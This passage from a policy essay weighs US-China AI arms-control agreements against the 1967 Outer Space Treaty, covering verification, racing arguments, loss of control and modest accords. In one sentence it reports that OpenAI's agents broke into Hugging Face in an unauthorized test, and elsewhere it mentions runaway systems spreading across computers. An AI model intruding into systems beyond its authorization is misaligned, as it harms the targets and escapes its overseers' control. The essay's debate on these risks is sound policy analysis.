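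A cap on training looks more promising because the largest training runs need enormous data centers. But satellite photos of a data center don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether a foreign company is renting them. Smaller training runs could also matter. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on 2,048 chips, or roughly eight weeks of continuous use. A cluster of that size would be much harder to find than a data center with tens of thousands of chips. As training methods become more efficient, smaller violations will matter, so a cap that inspectors can enforce this year may be too high in a few years. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. They also mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control.

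In 1966 neither the American nor the Soviet government knew who would reach the Moon first, so a ban on territorial claims protected both. Trump, by contrast, says that America leads in AI "by a lot". A government that is sure of winning has less reason to protect itself against losing, even if its confidence is misplaced. The United States and China are more likely to share a fear of people losing control of AI altogether, since that would harm both countries whoever was ahead. Even some promoters of the race now discuss this risk. Alexandr Wang, who once urged Congress to worry about China's AI spending and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

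Officials draw different conclusions from the danger. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defense is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Danger is a reason to go faster if the main threat is a rival's models. Fear of losing control of one's own models would instead be a reason to slow down, and only that fear resembles the mutual interest that helped produce the 1967 treaty.

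AI also doesn't stay in a few hands for long, although Trump is probably right that no third country is close to the United States and China. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the American frontier. Unlike the rockets a country needed to launch a satellite in 1967, these models can be downloaded by people around the world, and the two governments cannot recall them afterward.

Government control over companies mattered less in 1967, when states carried out nearly all spaceflight themselves. The treaty still made each country answerable for its companies. An equivalent rule for AI would be hard for governments to meet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American-based company. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, such a rule would have made the US government answer for a test it had not authorized. The White House accord on auditors and internal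 controls is a start, but companies join it voluntarily. This weakness also affects the new incident channel, because a government can pass on a warning only if its companies tell it what happened.

### The argument for agreeing anyway

Rendall and colleagues accept that cooperation is difficult but think racing is worse, for three reasons. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race could start a war, since faster military systems leave less time to think in a crisis. Because AI is so hard to measure, both sides may also misjudge who is stronger, and each could enter a war believing it had a good chance of winning. Third, people could lose control of the technology, which would harm even the country that won the race. The first two dangers are familiar from the nuclear arms race.

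Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would gain if both held back. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view because it undercounts the risks and treats the rival's choice as fixed. The dangers they list include a preventive war, in which a country attacks to stop its rival from building AGI, and a gradual transfer of power to machines that each do what their users asked. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one does not rule out the others. They concede that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race, but argue that China is not certain to do so and that the United States can influence its choice. On this view the main obstacle is mistrust, and an agreement could help by giving each government evidence of what the other is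 doing.

*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026), an opinion article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, makes a similar argument from recent history. American restrictions push China toward self-reliance, and Chinese advances then convince Washington that it needs more restrictions. Paraná thinks regular talks can interrupt this cycle without ending the rivalry. His account of the cycle is sensible, though the magazine's owners have an obvious interest in fewer American export controls.

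### Why each side may refuse

Supporters of racing have a reply that does not depend on mistrust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, and may eventually need AI to do some of the research. Slower progress would then delay safety as well as medical and economic benefits. This is a serious objection to a long halt, but a weaker one to a short pause or an exchange of testing methods. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, it evidently thought it could improve their safeguards first.

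AI also differs from orbital bombs in how much money is at stake. No company was selling bombs in orbit, and no investor lost money when the treaty banned them. Trump's remark about trillions of dollars suggests that he would judge any proposed limit on AI by its effect on the stock market.

Many Chinese commentators see American talk of a slowdown as a way to contain China. In an article from the state-run *Global Times*, republished by the Russian news agency Sputnik as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the telecommunications expert Ma Jihua says of American companies that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". He also predicted that no company would actually slow down, although OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some of their training that summer. The suspicion about containment has some basis, because when Dario Amodei called for pacing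 frontier AI development, he also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against the copying of American models.

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, has the opposite worry, that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. The two fears are compatible because they concern different slowdowns. China has reason to distrust an equal freeze, which would preserve the American lead, and the United States has reason to distrust a freeze it cannot verify, since China could keep working and catch up. The Outer Space Treaty avoided this problem because it froze nothing important. The United States and the Soviet Union could both keep trying to land on the Moon, so neither had to accept second place.

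Any agreement might also depend heavily on Trump. According to Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article, many Chinese strategists expect hostility to return when he leaves office, if not earlier, and Beijing wants concrete achievements that a later president might keep. China therefore has a reason to want a written agreement soon. A remark in a television interview will not bind Trump's successor, whereas the 1967 treaty was approved unanimously by the Senate.

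### What smaller agreements could do

The space record makes a few limited agreements plausible, because they ask each country to give up little:

- *Notice of incidents.* The new channel could become useful if the governments defined a serious incident and set a deadline for reporting it. Such a rule might have let NASA learn from Valentin Bondarenko's death before the Apollo 1 fire.
- *Help in an emergency.* The 1967 treaty obliges countries to assist astronauts in distress and to report dangers they discover in space. For AI, each government could promise to help shut down a runaway system that had reached computers on its territory, and to share the repair for any flaw it had used.
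- *A written ban on nuclear launch by AI.* This would turn the understanding of 2024 into a text that other nuclear powers could join. Nobody could verify it fully, but it would give officers in each country a rule to cite against anyone who proposed automation.
- *Shared testing methods.* Governments could compare ways of testing for dangerous abilities without handing over the models, much as NASA's offer of 1962 limited cooperation to sharing data, though a very detailed test for a weapon skill might help someone to train for it.

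None of the four limits the race itself. Bessent has said the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition", and the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before he and Trump reached Shenzhen. If the danger lies in how fast companies build more capable systems, a hotline will only help governments talk about an accident after it has begun. Notifying other governments of incidents works best for failures that people can survive and learn from.

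A larger agreement may require a crisis first. The Soviet Union separated space from its other demands only after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban. Liao expects deadly AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", and wants governments to work out in advance how such an error could start or widen a war. Negotiators would then at least have a draft ready when their leaders became willing to sign an agreement.
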